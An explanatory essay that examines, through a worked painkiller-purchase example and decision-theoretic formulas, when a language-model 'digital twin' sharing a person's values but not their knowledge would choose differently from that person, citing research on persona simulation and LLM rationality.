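# Would a model that shares a person's attitudes but not their knowledge decide as that person would?

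## What does it mean for a model to share a person's attitudes but not their knowledge?

A person's choices depend on what they want and what they believe. Researchers and companies now use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as stand-ins for particular people. The models answer surveys in a person's place, predict what the person would buy and, in some proposals, act on the person's behalf. A model may value outcomes exactly as the person does but have far more information, or lack facts that only the person has. It can then choose differently from the person despite sharing their attitudes.

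Suppose Ana has a headache and is choosing between a brand painkiller that costs 9 dollars and the store's own version, which costs 3. She would like to save the 6 dollars, but she doubts that the store version works and she wants the headache gone, so she buys the brand. Now suppose that a company has set up a language model as her stand-in. The model gives the same weight as Ana does to saving 6 dollars and to relief, but it also has the information that both painkillers contain the same active ingredient, so it picks the store version. Ana would choose the same one if she knew this fact, but she doesn't. Her purchase is a knowledge-dependent decision, one that she would make differently if she learned or forgot a particular fact.

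### Values, beliefs and attitudes

A value is how good or bad an outcome is to someone. A belief is what someone takes to be true, whether or not it is. Decision theorists express values numerically as utilities and beliefs as probabilities. For example, Ana's liking for 6 dollars is a value, and her doubt about the store brand is a belief.

Attitudes and knowledge are harder to separate when the thing being evaluated is a product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations ("Ana prefers X to Y") and distinguishes them from matters of fact. It also notes that preferences over goods are difficult to interpret, because whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. She cares about the result rather than the material.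 Similarly, Ana wants a 9-dollar box for what she thinks it will do, so her ranking of the two boxes depends partly on her beliefs about them.

The same holds for attitudes. An attitude is an overall evaluation of a thing, an action or a policy, such as a rating of how fair a law is. One standard account in psychology, which AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory* summarises, treats it as a sum:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

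Each *b* is the strength of a person's belief that the object has some attribute, and each *e* is how much the person likes or dislikes that attribute. Ana firmly believes that the store brand is cheap, which she likes, and weakly believes that it relieves pain, which she likes a great deal. Her stand-in has the same *e* for both attributes but a higher *b* for pain relief. Its attitude towards the store brand is therefore more favourable than hers, even though their values are the same. The argument needs only the claim that both *b* and *e* affect the total, though people may not really multiply and add in this way.

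Attitudes towards policies work the same way. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) discuss whether the United States should deport unauthorised immigrants. Citizens who think that immigrants are likely to be criminals tend to favour deportation, while those who think that immigrants only fill vacant, poorly paid jobs tend to oppose it. Two people who dislike crime equally could therefore disagree about deportation because they hold different beliefs about immigrants.

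This is a problem for the idea of sharing someone's attitudes without sharing their knowledge. If Ana and the model disagree about what the store brand does, they will probably disagree in their attitude towards it too. A researcher can establish only that the model is attitude-matched, meaning that it gives the same evaluations as Ana on the questions used for comparison. Suppose that a questionnaire asks how important saving money is to her, how much she minds pain and whether drug companies charge fair prices, and the model reproduces all three ratings. The model is attitude-matched on these questions, but none of them mentions store-brand painkillers, so the comparison doesn't reveal that Ana and the model disagree about the store brand.

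Ajzen and colleagues distinguish general attitudes, towards objects, groups, institutions and policies, from attitudes towards performing a specific act, such as hiring a particular person or visiting a particular park. They argue that predicting a specific act requires measuring the attitude towards that act. Whether someone who likes to save money will buy a particular box also depends on their beliefs about the box.

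### How researchers build a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and has to answer or choose as that person would. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) contrast it with a coarser practice, in which a researcher supplies a few demographic facts (age, gender, race, party) and treats the output as representing a whole segment of the population. In both cases, the model's persona is the description of the real or invented person it has to play.

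*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common method, in which a researcher gives a language model the transcript of a long survey and asks it to predict answers that the transcript does not contain. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, did this with 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours on more than 500 questions. For each participant, the team recorded every question the participant saw, the answer options and the answer. They set aside the answers they wanted the model to predict and put the rest, as plain text, into the prompt, which the model reads before it replies. Software then converted the reply back into survey codes.

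Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used both interviews and questionnaires in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An automated voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life story. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the researchers put each person's transcript in the prompt with an instruction to imitate that person. Such instructions are short and plain. One reproduced in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human", then tells the model to treat the person's recorded answers as evidence of behaviour.

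Some teams also change the model by fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts its numerical weights. Park and colleagues fine-tuned one model on other participants' interviews and surveys, paired with those participants' answers to the questions at issue. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a separate line of work that trains models on millions of choices by tens of thousands of experimental subjects, without putting any individual's history in the prompt.

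Most of this material concerns who a person is and what the person likes. The survey that Toubia and colleagues ran has 279 questions on personality, compared with 20 on crystallised intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge) and eight on financial literacy. No survey can cover everything a person does and does not know. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence by sorting a respondent's answers into a background profile for identity and knowledge, a profile of how the respondent approaches choices, and an evaluation profile for preferences and priorities. Ana's twin could have an excellent evaluation profile but almost nothing about medicines in its background profile, so its view of painkillers would have to come from another source.

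### Why the model's own knowledge comes along

That somewhere else is the model's training. (Here, a model "knows" a fact if training has left the fact recoverable from its weights, where it can influence what the model writes.) A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing by many authors, some of whom will have explained what is in a painkiller. Ana's transcript comes later, as a few thousand extra words in the prompt, and adds information about her without removing anything the model learned in training.

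In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that has absorbed the method for solving a problem cannot genuinely "unknow" it, so expert habits continue to shape its reasoning even when the prompt asks for a novice student. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, raise the same concern about digital twins and compare it with the curse of knowledge, the difficulty informed people have in imagining what it is like not to know. Simulated surveys rest on the premise that each persona should answer from its own described knowledge, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* Yet the same model plays every persona, including the respondent who has never heard of the product. They use the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where facts that the simulated person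 could not have known influence the answer.

Having a fact does not force a model to use it, though. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a reason to think that a model could in principle write as an ignorant person would. Let *u* be the next thing someone says, *c* the conversation so far, and *z* the speaker's hidden state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. Human speech then follows

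p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

In words, the chance of an utterance is an average over all the speakers who might be talking, with more weight on those who fit the conversation better. The text a model learns from includes writing by people who distrust store brands as well as by pharmacists. If Ana's transcript strongly suggests a distrustful speaker, a model that has learned this mixture of speakers well should produce distrustful text.

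Kang and colleagues also identify two obstacles. The first is that a few traits fit a vast range of people, so the context has to contain enough detail to single out one person. The second is that most simulation work uses chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions in one consistent, helpful voice. According to Kang and colleagues, that training weakens the connection between the context and the personality behind the reply. Ana's twin is probably a chat model, and a helpful assistant asked about painkillers would normally mention the active ingredient.

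### Four kinds of mismatch

A knowledge mismatch is any difference, in either direction, between what the model and the person believe or are aware of. In research on simulated learners, *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses "over-competence" for a simulator that shows knowledge or reasoning beyond its assigned profile, and "under-competence" for one that fails to show what the profile specifies. Finer distinctions help when predicting choices, because Ana could end up with the 9-dollar box for several reasons.

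In the simplest case, the model has a fact that Ana lacks. She has never compared the ingredients, so she makes a pessimistic guess. A line of print on the packet might be enough to change her mind.

If Ana is instead convinced that store brands contain less of the drug, her false belief has consequences that simply not knowing the fact would not. She would also pay extra for branded cough syrup, and she might take the words "same active ingredient" for a sales trick. A model that had only lost the true fact would not behave like this. It would also need the false belief and would have to apply it in the right places. Yuan and colleagues hold a simulated pupil to the same standard. A misconception should show up consistently on the problems it affects, and elsewhere the pupil should perform at its usual level, without random mistakes.

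Or perhaps the store brand sits on the bottom shelf and Ana never notices it. She is then unaware of the option, not unsure about it, so she assigns it no probability. Formal treatments of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, assume that preferences range over a specified set of alternatives. Ana's set contains one box and her twin's contains two, so they can agree on every value and every fact about the brand and still buy different painkillers. A survey can easily hide this difference, because a question that lists both products makes Ana aware of both.

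Finally, Ana may know things that the model doesn't. Perhaps the coating on the store brand upset her stomach last spring, her sister left a full box in the kitchen yesterday, or this branch is discounting the brand today. Such facts are private, local or recent, so a model trained on public text won't have them unless they came up in Ana's interview. Its answers may not reveal the gap, because a model can fill in traits that a description leaves out. Kang and colleagues expect that two separate runs from the same short description will often fill them in inconsistently.

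These mismatches can occur together. Ana's twin may have much more information than she does about the tablet's chemistry but none about her stomach, so calling it "better informed" could be misleading.

### Predicting a choice and making it

A proxy is anything that stands in for a person's choice, by either predicting it or making it. A delegate is a proxy whose choice takes effect for the person. Digital twins could serve as predictors or as delegates. Peng and colleagues mention simulating research participants as well as negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf, and Toubia and colleagues list advocacy and negotiation among possible applications.

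Suppose the maker of the 9-dollar painkiller uses its customers' twins to forecast how many customers it will lose to store brands. Ana's twin picks the store brand, so the company counts Ana as a lost customer, but she keeps buying its product. The twin's extra knowledge causes errors in the forecast even if that knowledge is true. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore ask a twin to reproduce a person's specific knowledge and characteristic gaps as well as their opinions. The same need arises when developers test an AI agent on simulated customers. Lee and colleagues warn that a simulated customer who already has the solution to the problem could be unnaturally cooperative and make the agent look better than it is.

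If Ana sends the twin to do her shopping, it buys the store brand, her headache goes away and she has 6 dollars left over. By her own values, she is better off than if the twin had copied her, because of the same knowledge that made the forecast wrong.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) distinguishes what we have most reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to do, which depends on our beliefs. The two coincide when we know the relevant facts. Given her doubt, it was rational for Ana to buy the brand, but she had more reason to buy the other box. A forecaster needs to know her beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and must allow for days when she does not act rationally on them, whereas a delegate trying to do what is good for her needs to know the facts.

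The delegate still needs all the relevant private facts about Ana, however. If the store brand's coating upsets her stomach and the twin has no record of it, the delegate will buy a box that makes her ill, and the forecaster will predict her choice wrongly. Missing private facts therefore harm both the purchase and the forecast, whereas extra true knowledge can improve the purchase while making the forecast worse. Even when the purchase improves, Ana might have wanted her delegate to buy what she would have bought, or to ask her before acting on a fact she had never heard. A questionnaire about money and headaches would not have recorded that preference.

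## When do the same values and different beliefs lead to different choices?

Ana and her twin want the same things from a painkiller but buy different boxes, because they disagree about whether the store version works. Most disagreements would not have this effect. The twin knows thousands of facts about headaches, tablets and pharmacies that Ana doesn't, and on most shopping trips none of them would change the purchase. Decision theory, which studies how values and beliefs combine into choices, can identify fairly precisely which differences matter, at least for someone who follows its standard rule.

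### The threshold between two options

That rule is to maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the theory has three parts: a utility for each possible consequence, a probability for each event, and a norm for combining the two. The norm is to multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results and prefer the act with the highest total:

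EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Now take two options, A and B, and one uncertain fact with probability *p*. If the fact holds, A is better than B by an amount *a*. If it does not hold, A is worse than B by an amount *b*. Weighting each difference by its probability gives A's advantage over B:

pa − (1 − p)b

This is positive, so A is the better choice, when

p > b / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, at which the person is indifferent between A and B. It depends on what the person stands to gain or lose, not on *p*. Two agents with the same *a* and *b* therefore have the same threshold, and they choose differently only if their probabilities fall on opposite sides of it.

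Medicine has its own version of this threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces to Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who does not. This is b/(a + b) in another form. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat if a streptococcal infection seems likely enough. If the benefit were four times the harm, "likely enough" would mean more than 20%.

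Ana's choice works the same way. Suppose one dollar is worth one unit to her and relief from the headache is worth 20. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) She and the twin agree that the brand has a 0.9 chance of working, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9. The store version is worth 20*p* − 3, where *p* is the probability that it works. The two options are worth the same at *p* = 0.6.

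The formula gives the same answer. If the store version works, its net value is 20 − 3 = 17, which is 8 more than the brand's. If it fails, Ana has spent 3 dollars and still has a headache, which is 12 worse than buying the brand. The threshold is 12/(8 + 12) = 0.6. The table adds Ben, a neighbour who shares Ana's values but is less doubtful about store brands.

| | Probability that the store version works | Worth of the store version | Worth of the brand | Purchase |
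|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 7 | 9 | brand |
| Ben | 0.7 | 11 | 9 | store version |
| Ana's twin | 0.9 | 15 | 9 | store version |

The twin's choice gives up an option worth 9 for one worth 7 according to Ana's beliefs, a loss of 2, but it is a gain of 6 according to the twin's. They can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about what to buy for her. *Slow persuasion* (2019) describes this as a belief-based conflict of interest, which typically arises between two parties who have the same objectives but start from different probabilities.

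The 0.6 threshold depends on the belief that the brand works nine times in ten. If the brand's chance of working is *q*, the store version is the better buy whenever p > q − 0.3, because saving 6 dollars is worth 0.3 of a relief valued at 20. Suppose the twin had information that the drug cures only half of headaches like Ana's, in either version. It would then assign 0.5 to the store version, as Ana does, but would still buy it, because the brand would be worth only 1 dollar after subtracting its price. Comparing their beliefs about a single fact shows whether they would choose alike only if they agree on everything else that bears on the choice.

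### How often a difference in belief changes the choice

Ben and the twin hold different beliefs about the store version (0.7 and 0.9), but both buy it. Two people's different beliefs lead to different choices only if the threshold lies between them. Where the beliefs fall can therefore matter more than how far apart they are. Someone at 0.58 and someone at 0.62 buy different boxes, while Ana buys the same box as a shopper who is certain that the store version is useless. *Rational decision making in medicine* calls the threshold a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision to act or not act.

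A researcher estimating how often a twin will choose differently from the person therefore needs to know the thresholds as well as the gaps between the twin's probabilities and the person's. Suppose the thresholds across all of a person's decisions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the twin's probability always differed from the person's by 0.4. The threshold would then fall between the two probabilities in 40% of decisions, and the twin would choose differently in those.

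The cost of these differences is a separate matter from their number. If *t* is the threshold, A's advantage over B can be rewritten as

(a + b)(p − t)

The term a + b measures the stakes, and p − t is the distance from the belief to the threshold. Their product is 20 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −2 for Ana and 20 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 6 for the twin, as before. If thresholds are evenly spread and the stakes are fixed, the average loss over all decisions, judged by the person's own beliefs, is the stakes times half the square of the gap between the two beliefs. Halving the gap would halve the number of changed choices but cut the average loss to a quarter.

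The same reasoning underlies the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this amounts to the average regret of someone who acts on the forecasts, across thresholds for acting spread evenly from 0 to 1.

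They also report an objection to that average, which applies equally to the 40% figure. Assel and colleagues had argued that averaging over the full range includes thresholds no clinician would consider plausible. For a given medical decision, the relevant range may run only from about 5% to 20%. If every threshold lay in that range, a twin at 0.9 and a person at 0.5 would always agree, while a twin at 0.2 and a person at 0.05 would always differ, even though their estimates are much closer together.

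Thresholds also vary with the kind of decision. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Personal values shift the threshold as well. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' proposed version of the formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as another has twice the threshold. The same disagreement between doctor and patient about how probable a disease is could therefore change one patient's treatment but not the other's.

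Prices also change the threshold in a shop. With Ana's values, the threshold for the store version is 0.85 if it saves her 1 dollar and 0.3 if it saves her 12 dollars. Shops that set prices to win over hesitant buyers may move thresholds closer to what buyers already believe, which would make close calls more common than an even spread suggests. So the 40% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for real life.

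### When a mismatch is harmless

Some decisions have no threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana has a coupon that makes the brand free. The brand is now worth 18 to her, and the store version would be worth at most 17, even if it were certain to work. Ana, Ben and the twin would all take the brand, whatever they believed about the store version's effectiveness.

A weaker condition is enough for agreement, namely that one option is better under the beliefs the parties actually hold. This is why Ben and the twin agree at the ordinary prices. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) applies this condition to teams of robots that have made different observations. If one joint action scores higher than every alternative under each robot's beliefs, the robots can agree on it even though their beliefs are inconsistent.

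In matters of pure taste, Ana and the twin choose alike for a different reason, which is that the twin's extra knowledge doesn't change either option's value to Ana. If she prefers mint-flavoured tablets to lemon ones, knowing how factories make the flavourings gives the twin no reason to choose lemon. But few choices are purely about taste. If the twin also has information that the lemon tablets act faster, the choice again involves beliefs about relief.

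Habits and rules can also make a fact irrelevant. Perhaps Ana buys whatever her mother bought, or never tries a new medicine on a working day. Her probability for the store version then doesn't affect what she buys, and correcting it wouldn't either. But the mismatch is harmless only if the twin follows the same habit or rule. A twin that had only her values and worked out the best purchase from the facts would break her rule whenever the facts favoured doing so.

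### When a mismatch does the most damage

Small differences in belief most easily change a choice when the options are close. According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), information influences actions most when someone is indifferent between several best options, since any small amount of it can break the tie. But the resulting losses are small. If Ana were at 0.59 and the twin at 0.61, they would buy different boxes, and each would regard the other's choice as a loss of 20 cents. Someone using the twin to forecast Ana's purchase would be wrong, but Ana would hardly notice the difference if the twin were buying for her.

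Higher stakes can make the twin's choice much worse by Ana's beliefs. Suppose Ana has a migraine and relief is worth 100 dollars to her. Her threshold for buying the store version rises to 0.84, but the twin puts its chance of working at 0.9 and still buys it. By the twin's beliefs the purchase gains 6 dollars, as it did with the ordinary headache, because the two boxes are equally likely to work and the store version is 6 dollars cheaper. By Ana's beliefs it now loses 34 dollars. If the twin is right about the tablets, Ana's objection would make her spend 6 dollars more than she needs to. But if she doubts them because of something the twin has no record of, such as a bad reaction last spring, the twin has risked leaving her with a migraine to save 6 dollars.

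The formula doesn't work for an option Ana has never heard of. Without a probability from her, we can't measure the gap or compute what the twin's choice loses by her beliefs. Her unawareness is harmless only when the twin would reject the option anyway. If the option is the best one by her values, a well-informed delegate should always take it, even though a forecaster should never predict that she will.

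### When values and beliefs do not settle the choice

Everything so far assumes that people maximise expected utility, but many do not. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known demonstration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as two separate choices. The first is between a 10% chance of 5 million dollars and an 11% chance of 1 million. The second is between 1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose the 10% chance of 5 million in the first case and the certain million in the second.

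No set of utilities can produce both answers. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of 1 million and 5 million, and let the utility of nothing be 0. The first answer requires

0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1)

The second requires u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), which simplifies to

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5)

The two answers contradict each other. The odds are known in both choices, so a twin with the person's utilities and the correct probabilities would still differ from the person on one of them if it maximised expected utility.

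One explanation is that people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a risk function, *r*, to the theory. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value becomes

worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to a good outcome that is not certain. Suppose that Ben is cautious in this way. The store version, with its 0.7 chance of working, is now worth −3 + 0.49 × 20 = 6.8 to him, and the brand is worth −9 + 0.81 × 20 = 7.2. Ben buys the brand. A twin with exactly his values and exactly his beliefs, but with no caution of this kind, buys the store version. Giving the twin more information about Ben's knowledge would not fix this.

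Some theorists would reply that the twin has Ben's values wrong. They keep expected utility by describing outcomes in more detail. For example, ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply ending up with nothing, because it includes regret. On this view, Ben dislikes having gambled and lost, and the twin is missing that dislike. The encyclopedia notes a standard worry that redescribing outcomes freely enough can make any pattern of choice fit the theory. Either way, asking Ben how much he values relief and money would not reveal the difference, so someone building the twin would also need to see how he chooses when outcomes are uncertain.

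People are also inconsistent from one day to the next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, work with a broad class of "near-rational" agents whose chance of picking an option depends on its expected utility without jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold. One member of the class is the logit model. If *d* is the store version's advantage over the brand and *s* is the amount of noise, the chance of buying the store version is

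1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

With s = 2 and no special caution, Ana buys the store version 27% of the time, Ben 73% and the twin 95%. Ben and the twin are on the same side of the threshold, so under the simple rule they always make the same choice. With noise, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 affects how often they choose the store version. A difference in belief can therefore make a forecast of how many boxes a shop will sell inaccurate, even if it doesn't change which option is best for a person.

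### How language models combine the two

A twin might also fail to apply a threshold at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on whether to screen patients for kidney disease, whom to suspect in a hidden-role game, and which of two experimental conditions would score higher. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and some for a decision, and checked whether a single underlying degree of belief could account for all the answers.

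Some of the decisions came in three forms that should have the same threshold. One stated the threshold, another gave the penalty for each of the two possible errors, and the third offered a bet. By the formula above, a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/3. The other thresholds were 20%, 10% and 5%. The strongest models stayed close to the intended threshold in all three forms. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. A weak model with Ana's values and beliefs could therefore buy a different box depending on how the researcher described the purchase.

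The models in this experiment were not playing particular people, so it does not show that a strong model can apply a particular person's threshold. Smolin and Wilder also found that the probability a model states can vary with the reasoning it happens to write first. In the two models they examined for this, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case. Near a threshold, this variation could change a twin's purchase from one run to the next.

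A model can choose consistently and still choose differently from people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans, with either the exact odds or a list of past results. The models and people had the same information, so private knowledge could not explain the differences. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the highest average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. None of the leading models' choices correlated closely with the human choices, and the highest correlation was 0.42.

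The human figure is probably low because the researchers based the study on three pairs of gambles that bring out people's departures from this rule. Someone who departs from it may still be maximising expected utility. The benchmark agent maximises money, but a person for whom a second 100 dollars matters less than the first can reasonably turn down the gamble with the higher average payoff. The models had no particular person's utilities to work from, and the reasoning models behaved as though every dollar were worth the same. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default.

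Older models showed the same tendency when predicting other people's choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about which of two gambles a person would take, across nearly 10,000 problems. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

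Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. On questions about preferences, the larger and newer models gave more human-like answers, including answers that violate expected utility. Claude 3 Opus matched the human majority on four questions out of six. On questions about beliefs, the larger and newer models gave more rational answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences. The models may instead have seen these famous questions, along with the usual human answers, in their training text. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce that risk, so their result is the better guide to how a reasoning model handles an unfamiliar choice.

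Training matters here as well as size. When Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models, those trained for mathematical reasoning were the ones that followed average payoffs. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins also tend to reason more consistently than the people they copy. If Ben's twin runs on a reasoning model, it will probably buy the store version even if it has Ben's values and his 0.7, unless its builder has also given it evidence of Ben's caution.

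## Can two agents hold the same attitudes for different reasons?

The painkiller example started from Ana's utilities and probabilities, so it was easy to see where she and her twin disagreed. Someone building a twin usually starts with a record of how Ana rates things and what she chooses. Different combinations of values and beliefs can produce the same record, and they may lead to different choices once the facts or the options change.

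### How different beliefs add up to the same rating

In what psychologists call the expectancy-value model, a person's attitude is the sum of their beliefs, each multiplied by an evaluation. The social psychologist Martin Fishbein arrived at the model through learning theory, and he and Icek Ajzen set it out in 1975. *The Determinants of Attitude Formation* (Otway and Fishbein, 1976) treats the strength of each belief, *b*, as a subjective probability. Only salient beliefs count, those the person has in mind. AURA Lab says there are a handful, and Otway and Fishbein expect few because people can attend to only about five to nine items at once. Otway and Fishbein also connect the model to decision theory by treating the expected utility of an option as the person's attitude towards choosing it.

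Suppose that only two attributes of nuclear power matter to Ana and her twin. Both rate low carbon emissions at +2 and serious accidents at −3. Ana gives a probability of 0.9 to nuclear power being low in carbon and 0.3 to serious accidents. Her twin gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1.

Ana: 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.9

Twin: 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.9

The twin is less convinced than Ana of the benefit of nuclear power but also less worried about the danger, so they rate it the same. Suppose they both rate a plan for wind farms higher, at 1.5. If both then learn that nuclear accidents cannot happen, the danger no longer lowers their ratings of nuclear power, and Ana's rises to 1.8 and the twin's to 1.2. Ana now prefers nuclear power, while the twin still prefers the wind farms.

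Ana's reaction to this news is hard to predict from her original rating. Given her two evaluations, any pair of beliefs that satisfies 2b₁ − 3b₂ = 0.9 produces that rating. Her belief about carbon could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1, so her rating after the news could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.

Matching attitudes can also hide differences in values. A model with the same beliefs as Ana, but evaluations of +1 for low carbon and 0 for accidents, would also rate nuclear power at 0.9. The news would not change its rating, because its evaluation of accidents is 0.

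Otway and Fishbein tried the model on 30 people at an American university institute for energy research. Each person rated 12 attributes as good or bad and separately judged how far nuclear power had them. Totals combining the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the same people's direct ratings of nuclear power, compared with 0.22 for the belief scores alone and 0.39 for the evaluations alone. The sample was small and unusually well informed, but the result supports the idea that an attitude depends on both beliefs and evaluations.

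The researchers then compared the ten people most favourable to nuclear power with the ten least favourable. Both groups thought that it created noxious waste and could affect large numbers of people at once. Both also wanted good value for money and essential social benefits, but only the supporters were confident that nuclear power provided them. Both groups firmly believed that nuclear power was in the hands of big government or business, which the supporters liked and the opponents disliked. An overall rating of nuclear power would not show whether a difference in beliefs or in values lay behind it.

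### What happened when officials played members of the public

People can also reproduce someone's attitude without reproducing the beliefs behind it. In *Nuclear Energy*, Thomas, Swaton and colleagues (1980) gave a questionnaire about nuclear power to senior Austrian civil servants who worked on energy. About five weeks later, 35 of them answered it again, this time playing an average citizen "who does not have any specific knowledge about energy matters" and relies on newspapers, television and conversations with friends. The researchers told 17 to play a supporter of nuclear power and 18 an opponent, then compared their answers with those of real supporters and opponents.

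The officials who played opponents reproduced the opponents' overall attitude well. On a scale from −900 to +900, their average was −259.4, compared with −275.5 for the real opponents. But the averages were close partly because the officials' errors offset each other. They underestimated how strongly opponents linked nuclear power to what the researchers call psychological risks, such as large accidents and dangers beyond a person's control (11.5 instead of 13.5, on a scale from −15 to +15), which made their imagined opponent less hostile than the real ones. They also made the imagined opponent more hostile by assuming that opponents doubted the economic benefits, when real opponents were roughly neutral about them (−1.8 instead of 0.4).

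Officials playing supporters made a more serious mistake. They assumed that supporters did not associate nuclear power with psychological risks, rating the strength of that association at −1.7 on average, whereas real supporters scored 3.7. Real supporters accepted that the risks existed and favoured nuclear power anyway. A campaign to reassure the public about accidents might therefore strengthen their support, but it would have little effect on the supporters the officials imagined, who were not worried about these risks.

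Thomas and colleagues consider the officials largely accurate overall. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the public answered before a series of government debates on nuclear energy and the officials answered after them. But the officials' own views also seem to have influenced their answers in role, which correlated with their personal answers at 0.61 for evaluations and 0.44 for beliefs. A digital twin can have a similar problem if the model's own information affects the persona it plays, and a close match on overall attitude would not rule this out.

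### Why choices cannot separate beliefs from values

Watching Ana's choices instead of asking for her ratings does not solve the problem. Suppose an insurer offers her a contract that pays 100 dollars if she falls ill next year and costs her 40 dollars if she stays well. Her twin puts the chance of illness at 0.5 and values a dollar at 1 whether she is ill or well. The contract is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 to the twin, so it accepts.

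Ana accepts too, but she puts the chance of illness at only 0.2. She expects to need money much more if she is ill, so a dollar is worth 2.5 to her if she is ill and 0.625 if she is well. The contract is therefore also worth 30 to her (0.2 × 2.5 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 40).

Their agreement extends to every contract the insurer could offer. Let *p(s)* be the twin's probability for a state of the world *s*, such as Ana being ill, and let *u(x, s)* be the utility of an outcome *x* in that state. Ana's probabilities are *q(s)*, and her utilities are the twin's multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Each term in her expected utility is then

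q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x, s) = p(s) × u(x, s)

Her own probability cancels out, leaving the twin's term. Here *p* is (0.5, 0.5) for being well and ill, and *q* is (0.8, 0.2), so the multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The same construction works for any other probabilities, as long as they aren't zero for a state that is possible under *p*. A researcher couldn't determine from any record of Ana's choices, however long, whether she expects illness half the time or simply needs money more when she is ill.

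If a doctor persuades both of them that the chance of illness is 0.1, they choose differently. The contract is now worth 10 − 36 = −26 to the twin, which turns it down. It is worth 25 − 22.5 = 2.5 to Ana, so she still accepts. A model that had learned only from her choices could have predicted every one of them until she saw the doctor.

Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Leonard Savage built this assumption into his axioms for expected utility, under which a person's choices determine a single set of probabilities. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler let utility vary with events and find that the probabilities are no longer unique, although they offer an economic argument for selecting one set. The assumption is reasonable for a small bet on a football match between teams Ana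 doesn't care about, but much less reasonable for health insurance.

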